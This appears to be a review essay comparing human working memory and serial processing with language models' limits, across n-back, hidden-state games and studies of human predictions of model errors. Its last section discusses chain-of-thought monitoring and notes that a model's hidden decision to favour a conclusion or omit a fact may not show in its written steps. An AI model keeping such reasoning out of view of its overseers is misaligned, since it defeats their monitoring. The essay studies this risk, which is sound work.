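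Newer models may not have this weakness. Wang and colleagues gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Given ordinary instructions, all the models scored close to perfect on all ten, including backward span and n-back. They repeated lists of up to 20 digits without error, almost three times the people's average.

Telling the models to behave like people with limited memory did not reproduce human mistakes. When models under this instruction got a list wrong, they gave the right number of digits 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people. They tended to change one or two digits in the middle and get the rest right. In people, a wrong digit was followed by another 71 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the models, apparently because a person loses a whole stretch of the list.

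### Tests of control

The last two rows of the table come from tests that require little storage. In the flanker task, participants respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the others. X and C require one response and B and V require the other, so in "BBCBB" the outer letters match the wrong response. People make few errors on such rows but respond more slowly.

The models did well when all the letters called for the same response. On conflicting rows, they were right about half the time, as they would be if they guessed between two responses. De Langis and colleagues point out that the models may have had trouble ignoring the outer letters or identifying the centre one. Rows in which all the letters agree don't test whether a model can identify the centre.

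Written steps largely solved the problem, raising the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on conflicting rows from 47 to 91 per cent and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64 to 98.5 per cent. Finding the middle of a row of at most 11 letters is not a deep computation, so this is another case in which written steps help with a task that should fit within the models' layers.

In the card-sorting test, participants match cards by colour, shape or number. They infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Adults typically need about two trials to work out the new rule. With instructions adapted from those for people, none of the six language models scored above 32 per cent. Choosing one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33 per cent. When the prompt also explained a good strategy, the best score was 52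 per cent, from a 72-billion-parameter model.

It is unclear what kind of mistake the models made. In the earlier version of the study, 31 to 50 per cent of their answers followed the previous rule, while in the published version at most 10 per cent did. Overall accuracy was low in both versions. Writing out steps did not reliably help here, and some reasoning models reached a limit of 30,000 tokens before finishing.

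Neither result fits the contrast between memory load and serial depth very well. A participant sorting a card needs the last rule tried and the response to it, and both are in the model's input. The models seem to fail at selecting the right information and acting on it. Wang's ten tests included neither task, so they don't show whether the newest models have overcome the problem.

### The n-back test

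In an n-back test, the participant compares each new letter with the one *n* places earlier. Suppose the test is 2-back and the letters so far are K, T, R, K. The last K does not match the T two places back, so the correct answer is "no match". But it does match the K three places back. Psychologists call such a near miss a lure, and people often wrongly accept lures.

A 2024 study found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on the *n*-back task as *n* rose from one to three, and concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about three. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) found a simpler reason for part of the decline. Hu and Lewis asked each model to name the letter it was comparing with the current one. The weakest models named the letter one place back even when the task was 2-back or 3-back. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-performing model, began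 2-back correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the list, as its own mistakes accumulated in the text.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99 per cent of the time on 2-back and 93 per cent on 3-back. On 10-back it was right 57 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent when the prompt included worked examples of all the easier versions. Naming the letter is a short written step, so these scores may be higher than if the model could answer only "match" or "no match".

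Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, ran a stricter version of the test on 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models chose between two symbols for "match" and "no match", and the prompt contained the correct answers for all the earlier letters, so a model could not be misled by its own mistakes. Gong measured sensitivity (*d*′), the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. A *d*′ of zero means the model cannot tell them apart.

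The median *d*′ fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.91 on 4-back and 0.52 on 6-back. On 2-back, the models accepted a median of 79 per cent of the lures next to the correct position, but only 4 per cent of other non-matches. Few of the models had drifted to an easier task, since another value of *n* fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models on 4-back or above. Gong did not test people, but both the decline and the errors on lures are well established in human studies.

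### Finding the right letter and misreading it

A person doing 4-back has to keep twice as many letters in mind as a person doing 2-back. The model has the same 24-letter list in its input for both tasks, so having more to store can't explain its errors. Its layers must be failing either to find the right letter or to use it after finding it.

Gong compared these two explanations. The first is that attention is too blurred to separate adjacent positions, so it falls partly on a neighbouring one. The second is that attention reaches the right position, but information about other letters interferes with the decision.

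Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task, then examined the matches that models had missed. These heads gave a neighbouring position more attention than the correct one in only 16 per cent of misses on 2-back and 7 to 8 per cent on 3-back and 4-back. In about half of the misses, the heads attended to the correct position but their output favoured the wrong answer. In roughly another third, their output favoured the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

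When a model accepted a lure, its heads were nearly always attending to the lure. This does not by itself support the first explanation, because these heads search for the current letter, and on such trials that letter is at the lure's position. The model then has to use the letter's position to decide whether it is a match. A probe trained on the model's internal numbers distinguished lures from true matches almost perfectly, and it correctly identified 95 per cent of the lures that models had accepted on 2-back. The models' own answers separated the two only slightly better than chance. So the position was available inside the network, but the models made little use of it when answering.

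To find out what causes the errors, Gong also altered the models while they were running. Making the important heads focus more sharply raised *d*′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about the letters at the other earlier positions raised it by 0.60, and *d*′ improved in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *n*. Removing the same amount of random information had no effect. With less information about the other letters, the largest model did better on 3-back (3.38) than it normally did on 2-back (2.42). This method isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know which letter is correct.

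Interference explains these results much better than blurred attention does, at least for models of this size. Theories of human working memory also attribute lure errors to competition among items that a person still remembers. Venturino's participants likewise had the most trouble when the values they tracked were all of one kind. People and models therefore resemble each other in more than their scores, though nobody can yet inspect a person's memory at each trial as Gong inspected the models.

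The n-back task, by contrast, needs almost no serial depth. One layer can copy the letter from *n* places earlier to the current position, and the next can compare the two letters. Gong trained two-layer transformers to do this, and with a common way of encoding positions, their *d*′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 for every *n* from one to six. The pretrained models had more layers than this, from 6 to 48.

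This shows that models can fail at a shallow task when similar items compete. It contradicts the simplest account of how models differ from people, in which models fail only when a task is too deep. But their limit still differs from a person's. Someone who loses track in 4-back may no longer have the letter, whereas the model still has it but misuses it. Better models also fail this way less often, as Wang's report of near-perfect n-back scores shows, while even the strongest models Greenblatt tested failed at chains of four facts.

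### Information kept out of the text

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, object that tests such as digit span and n-back do not measure working memory in a model, because a model, unlike a person, can look back at earlier items. The objection is sound, so a digit span of 50 shows how well a model copies text. It does not undermine Gong's argument, because Gong already assumes that the list stays in view and asks why the model fails anyway.

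To test memory without a visible list, Huang and colleagues told models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and not reveal it. They then asked whether it was a particular number, and repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, starting afresh each time. If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its ten probabilities of saying yes should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, meaning they almost always said no, whichever number they were asked about.

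The test can show that a model hasn't chosen a number, but it can't confirm that it has. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, with most of its yes answers for the number 7. It could have chosen 7 beforehand, or it could have chosen no number and answered yes to 7 because 7 was a plausible answer. Its totals for other ranges, 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20, favour the second explanation.

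In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A person can play by keeping one object in mind. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 75 questions on average and answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5 per cent of games. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never got through all 250.

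Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But missing memory explains only part of the problem, because GPT-4o still failed in 72.5 per cent of games when the prompt named the object at every step and ranked all the objects by properties such as size and weight.

The third test resembles a magic trick. The model has to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, and then move, set aside and discard numbers as instructed. The last remaining number should equal the one it set aside. Of the 11 models that gave answers without written steps, nine succeeded in no more than 6 per cent of trials and the best in 26 per cent. Among models trained to reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini in 97 per cent of trials.

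A model can pass this test by giving the same number twice, and about two-thirds of the successes of o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number 7. The task also combines hidden information with a long chain of dependent steps, so either could cause a failure. The scripted replies between the instructions contain no numbers, so without written steps the model can't return an intermediate result to its first layer. People might also do poorly, since they would have to rearrange up to eight numbers in their heads, but Huang and colleagues tested no people on any of the three tasks.

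They go too far in describing the failures as a fundamental limit of the architecture, because a transformer can pass unwritten results forward to later positions, as DeepSeek V3 did with the atomic numbers at its filler dots. Yet DeepSeek V3 had a total of zero in the number game. It seems to lack the habit of making an arbitrary choice and keeping to it. Training on text does little to instill that habit, since a model can usually produce a plausible reply without having chosen anything.

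A person can silently choose a number and remember it for as long as they rehearse it. This gives people an advantage over these models, although models usually do better on tests of storage.

### Competing answers across the layers

People take longer over some questions because a wrong answer comes to mind first. Asked for the capital of Illinois, many think of Chicago before Springfield. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) looks for a similar pattern across a model's layers, using the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favours the right answer over the wrong one.

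Researchers tested 18 language models on state and national capitals, unusual animals (is a whale a fish or a mammal?), sentences that conflict with gender stereotypes, and simple logical arguments. On questions with a tempting wrong answer, the models generally settled on the right one in a later layer. Some medium-sized models first favoured the tempting answer, then the correct one. In the capitals test, the smallest model favoured the wrong city throughout, while the largest, with 405 billion parameters, favoured the right one throughout.

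Hu and colleagues then tested whether these changes could predict human behaviour. Their human data included accuracy, response times, how often people pressed backspace while typing a capital, and how far they moved the mouse towards the wrong animal category. In many cases, measures taken across all the layers improved on predictions based on the model's final output alone, but many combinations of model and measure explained almost none of the variation between questions. Larger models predicted human behaviour better on logical arguments but worse on animal categorisation.

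Naming a state capital takes one retrieval, and people are slow on Illinois because Chicago competes with Springfield. The similarity between people and models is again in how interference affects them, which is little evidence of how many dependent steps either can complete. These experiments don't show that a model's layers correspond to moments of human thought, or that questions that take people longer need more layers in a model.

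### Visual tasks that people solve item by item

Human response times are more closely tied to serial processing when people have to inspect objects one at a time. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) gave three such tasks to people and to models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the first test, participants saw six geometric drawings and had to find the one that broke a rule the others followed. Models were least accurate on the rules that took people longest (a correlation of −0.73 across 37 rules). In the second, participants counted one to eight shapes. In the third, they judged whether two letter-like shapes, one of them rotated, were the same or mirror images. The further the shape was rotated, the longer people took and the more errors models made. Over the first 90 degrees,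 the correlation between human time and model accuracy was −0.88.

Budny and colleagues infer that people spend extra time on extra steps, which the models cannot take. If so, people's time on a problem would be a useful measure of how much a model needs written steps. The correlations alone don't establish this, because some problems are harder for everyone. Models and people also tended to get the same rules wrong (a correlation of 0.75).

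The counting task is more informative because the researchers varied how easy it was to tell the shapes apart. Some shapes overlapped and some didn't, and they were either all one colour or all different colours. Models did much worse when shapes overlapped. Distinct colours helped models considerably but made no significant difference for people. A model can use colours to list the shapes in words, such as "the red one" and "the blue one".

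With training in written reasoning, models reached 99.7 per cent on separate shapes in different colours, but did not improve significantly on overlapping ones. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate the images, counted separate shapes perfectly and was nearly perfect at the rotation task, but it too gained nothing on overlapping shapes.

Counting eight shapes is therefore serial mainly in the sense that people do it one shape at a time. A circuit can count any number of objects at a fixed depth once they have been distinguished. The models seem to struggle with overlapping shapes because they have trouble telling them apart, and Budny and colleagues mention interference between visual elements. Rotation is a better candidate for a serial limit, but the image tool both gave the model more steps and rotated the picture, which people have to do mentally.

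In all three tasks, the problems that took people longer were also harder for models, so human effort is not always a poor guide to what is hard for models. The shapes stay in view, so people have little to remember, and their effort is mostly the time they spend.

### Human time and the length of written reasoning

When a model is allowed to write out its steps, the number of tokens it produces can also be compared with the time people take. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that reasoning models wrote more on the problems that took people longer, both among problems of the same kind and across different kinds.

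A person working alone and a model writing text both have to do most of their steps one after another, even steps that don't depend on each other, so both take longer as the total number of steps rises. For example, a person multiplying 37 × 48 has to work out the four products of digits one at a time, and so does a model that writes them all down.

The flanker task is one exception to the match. People respond more slowly when the outer letters call for a different response from the middle one, but the reasoning models that de Langis and colleagues tested wrote equally long chains of thought whether the letters conflicted or not. The models often used several hundred tokens for a decision that takes a person less than half a second.

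A correspondence between how long people take and how much models write is evidence about serial work, unlike the errors on n-back and the competition between capital cities. But it applies to models that can write out their steps, so it doesn't contradict the mismatch between people without paper and models without written steps.

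## How well people predict which problems models find hard

Few researchers have asked people to look at a problem and predict how a model will do on it, and the two best-known studies, both from 2024, used models that are now old. Scores on shared tests show which problems both people and models have trouble with, but they don't measure how well people can make this prediction.

### Expected difficulty and actual errors

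*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams of up to 20 letters, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered multiple-choice science questions, and carried out practical edits such as reformatting a list. Each question came in 15 wordings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total.

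The researchers also surveyed people, mostly non-experts, about how hard such questions were. For each task except science, where human ratings already existed, they looked for a simple feature that tracked people's expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They then scored every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of the time that people would expect an average person to fail it. The sum 24,427 + 7,120 scores 35, adding a 20-digit number to a 22-digit one scores 99, and unscrambling "efe" scores 18.

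On average, people's expectations of difficulty were a useful guide. Every model got fewer answers right as the expected difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM family of models on addition. But models still got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent correct even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and still made mistakes on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

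Zhou and colleagues also computed a "difficulty concordance" score, which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Models trained to follow instructions got more answers right than models without that training, but had lower concordance. A model that adds 50-digit numbers but sometimes gets 3,913 + 92 wrong is harder to predict than one that fails at every addition.

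For addition, people's expectations of difficulty matched the number of carries better than any other feature. Furst and Hitch's students tended to forget carries, whereas a circuit can compute them all at once. Models still did worse on sums with more carries, but those sums also tend to have more digits, so the results don't show that carrying itself was the problem. The models were also allowed at least 256 tokens to reply to each addition problem, so they may not have answered directly.

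People could not make up for bad predictions by checking the results. In a second survey, participants judged whether models' answers were right. The only problems on which they rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. The models also did not decline to answer more often as questions got harder.

Asking a model how hard a problem is doesn't help much either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.185 with success. Accuracy was about 67 per cent in each of the two quarters rated easiest, 59 per cent in the next quarter and 38 per cent in the one rated hardest. So the models could pick out the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest did little to predict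 success.

### Predicting one answer from another

People who use a model also learn from its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

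For most random pairs of questions, the second answer did not change people's minds. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would, and used more of those in later rounds. By the end, BERT could predict these pairs fairly well, which suggests that people generalise in a consistent way. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method based only on whether the model's answer had been right.

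Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and compared them with the real answers of eight models. The score for each question was

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it would be right. The number *α* sets the cost of trusting a wrong answer. A user with a given *α* should rely on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), so *α* = 99 describes someone who needs to be 99 per cent sure. The researchers scaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

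| How sure the user must be | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and the worst when they carried a very large one, though the second difference is small. In the last row, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of getting those questions right. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, the figure is about 61 per cent. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions and a stand-in for the people, this one-point gap is weak evidence that better models mislead users more. The more striking result is that people would have been fairly confident about the questions that each model got wrong.

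Two of the failures that Vafa and colleagues chose as examples involve serial tasks. People who saw Llama 2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could work out ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)), but it could not. The model also tracked three football players correctly as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem. A person who can follow one set of swaps can nearly always follow another of the same kind, so it was reasonable to expect the same of the model.

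### Questions that people find easy

More recent studies have mostly looked for problems that are easy for people and hard for models, without asking anyone to predict the results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing expectations. Google published the benchmark in November 2026, with 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

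A question could serve as the starting point for a group only if it was simple to explain, needed no special knowledge, and had "shock value", meaning that failure would look absurd in such a capable model. At least one of five recent models also had to have got it wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark therefore collects cases where a reviewer's expectations had already turned out wrong for some model, and it can't show how common such cases are among easy questions in general.

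The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right consistently, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Some drop is unavoidable, since four answers that are each 97 per cent likely to be right will all be right only 89 per cent of the time. With several tries, these models reached 100 per cent, so they were able to answer every question, but not reliably. A person who sees one correct answer is therefore likely to expect too much consistency, as Vafa's participants did with the football players.

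Few of the remaining errors seem to come from a lack of written steps. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main visual errors as misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. As with the overlapping shapes in Budny's experiment, writing more doesn't help a model that has misread the picture. These gaps may not last, because models made significant progress on the benchmark in the six months before its release, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

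Without such selection, people and models can agree quite well on which problems are hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares them on 160 problems that involve inferring the best explanation. The correlation between people's accuracy on each problem and the share of models that solved it was 0.668. People got 84.6 per cent right on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7 per cent on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, which is about what guessing would give. Someone who predicted these models' errors from which problems they found hard themselves would have done well. But the models could write out their reasoning, so the result is little help in identifying which problems need written steps.

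### Why a need for paper is a poor guide

None of these studies asked people whether they would want paper for a problem and then checked whether a model needed written steps. That judgement might mislead for several plausible reasons, some better supported than others.

People notice memory load much more than serial depth. They immediately feel the strain of holding five numbers during a multiplication. A long chain of steps with one item to hold takes patience, but no step feels harder than the one before. If people want paper when their memory is strained, they will ask for it in cases where a model may not need it, because the model has the whole problem in its input.

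Zhou's finding that expected difficulty follows the number of carries fits this explanation, though people may simply associate carries with longer sums. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* gives clearer evidence that people rely on rereading. An earlier study had found that people did reasonably well on puzzles designed to trip up models. The new experiment reproduced that result only when participants could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When rereading was harder, people did worse than a range of models. Without writing any steps, Llama 2 70B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every puzzle.

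People's accuracy therefore depends on whether the text stays in view, while a model always has access to it. The experiment didn't record how much effort people felt. Testing the explanation properly would require varying load and depth separately and asking participants when they would want to write something down.

Another possible reason is that recalling a well-known fact hardly feels like a step to people. In Collins and Quillian's experiment, an extra level in a chain of familiar categories added very little time. But one more look-up can cause a model to fail. Opus 4.5 could usually recall two numbers and add them without written steps, but it nearly always failed when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum.

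That shows the step is hard for the model. It is less certain that people overlook it, because none of these experimenters asked people to count the steps in a question. People who overlook a step can also still predict correctly if the model has learned a shortcut, as Haiku apparently had from Dallas to Austin. Their predictions will probably be wrong mainly for unusual combinations of familiar facts.

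The best-supported reason people mispredict which problems are hard for models is that they expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found this in laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*. People treat a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of the system's overall ability. This distorts their expectations and can lead them to reject a useful system because of one mistake on a task they find easy.

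Vafa's results show the same habit. According to BERT's predictions, people were more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would not have changed their expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would have been more likely to change them. That is sensible if every solver finds the colour question easier. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) adds that people in Vafa's work predicted other people's performance well and language models' performance poorly.

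The assumption is hard to correct. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. The assumption is often roughly right, as the abductive reasoning problems show, but it doesn't help people predict the exceptions. To predict, for example, that a model will multiply four-digit numbers more reliably than it evaluates nested brackets, a person needs to know something about how the model works.

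### Familiarity as a rival explanation

A model's training, rather than its depth, may explain its strengths. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argue that researchers should understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve, which was predicting the next word in a large body of text. On this view, a model does well on tasks that were common in that text and badly on rare ones, regardless of how many steps they take.

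One of their tasks is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Every letter can be decoded independently, so the task has almost no serial depth, yet the models of the time made mistakes on it. Depth can't explain those mistakes, or why Qwen3 failed on He's control tasks, which a shallow circuit can solve but which came in an unfamiliar format.

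*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a later paper, supports the role of familiarity. Overall, models' accuracy on French trivia fell from 60 to 52 to 48 per cent from beginner to intermediate to expert questions, as the questions got harder for people. The researchers then gave five French speakers questions on the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. On the hardest topics, people did better than the models and declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. The researchers suggest that a model's accuracy depends on how much its training text said about a topic. The way they chose the topics partly explains the contrast, because they selected them by the models' scores, and a model that is already near chance on beginner questions can't do much worse on expert ones.

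Familiarity can lead people and models to find the same problems hard, or different ones. In Zhou's geography questions, models did worse on less popular cities, which people also expected to be harder. *The Shared Word* (2026), which includes tests of two GPT-5.6 models on Dutch word puzzles, reports that familiar answers were easier for both models and people. The difference in what people and models find hard should be greatest where people's experience differs most from the training text. For example, someone who has kept a shop in a small town knows things about it that few people have written down.

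Chains of facts are harder for the familiarity account to explain, but not impossible. Opus 4.5 knew nearly all the separate facts in Greenblatt's questions, and it got almost all the full questions right with written steps but far fewer without them. Limited depth explains this easily. A defender of familiarity could reply that written steps turn one rare question into several common ones. That reply works for Greenblatt's questions, because he chose combinations that people are unlikely to have written about.

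The small models in Yao's study separate the two accounts better because they were all trained on the same data, so any given question was equally familiar to all of them. Models with more layers still did far better, and longer chains needed more layers. Only the extra layers can explain the improvement, although they also added parameters.

Familiarity and depth are both needed to explain which problems models find hard. Familiarity helps determine whether a model has learned to carry out a step, and depth limits how many steps it can chain before it has to write something. Someone predicting whether a model can answer correctly without writing out steps should therefore consider how common such problems are in writing and how many steps depend on an earlier result. The amount a person would have to remember is much less relevant.

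### Reading a model's written steps

Researchers and AI companies read models' written steps to look for errors or harmful intentions. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues defended this practice partly by arguing that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks" (quoted by Brown-Cohen and colleagues). A transformer can't carry out a long enough chain of dependent steps without writing out intermediate steps.

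"Hard" in that sentence means requiring a lot of serial computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. An ordinary computer can solve this problem in a reasonable time, but under widely believed conjectures no low-depth circuit can do so for large cases. A reader who takes "hard" to mean hard for a person will apply the argument to the wrong problems.

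Most people would need to write out every partial product and carry to multiply two four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash got nearly all such products right without writing any steps. When a model like that does write them out, the steps may show the method taught in schools rather than the one the model used, much like Haiku's account of how it had added 36 and 59. The steps can still help check the answer, but they are weak evidence of how the model found it.

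Suppose a model has to name the flower of the Nth state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. It writes, "He died at 37, and the 37th state was Nebraska", and then gives the answer. Writing those two facts probably helped it reach the answer a lot, since even Gemini 3 Pro got most of Greenblatt's three-hop questions wrong without written steps. But a reader who already knows the facts may think the sentence is padding.

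Testing the model is safer than guessing whether it needs written steps. A reader can ask the same model the same question many times and require a direct answer, ideally adding filler tokens or repeating the question within the prompt, because a plain direct answer can understate the model's ability. If the model usually succeeds, it doesn't need the steps, though it may still use them when it writes them. If it usually fails even then but succeeds when it can write out the steps, it needs them.

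Such a failure doesn't reveal its cause, which affects how long the model will need written steps. If the model has enough layers but never learned a suitable method, further training could remove the need, as it did for the two-layer models that learned to multiply. If the chain is too long for the layers, the developer would have to change the architecture or find a shallower method. The need for written steps also varies between models. Without them, GPT-6 Astra solved much longer mathematics problems than earlier models could.

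A model's written steps may leave out something a reader wants to know, even when the model needs those steps to get the answer. A model can't do a long calculation in one forward pass, but a decision to favour one conclusion or omit a fact might take only a few dependent steps, so limited depth doesn't guarantee that the decision will appear in the text.

The steps also have to be readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging this by testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and by considering what training rewarded. A model that learned to write by imitating people will tend to use words in their ordinary sense, but training on difficult problems also rewards any text that leads to the right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. They think written reasoning is probably still quite readable because imitation has so far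 shaped it more than training on difficult problems has, but that much more of the latter could make it less readable.
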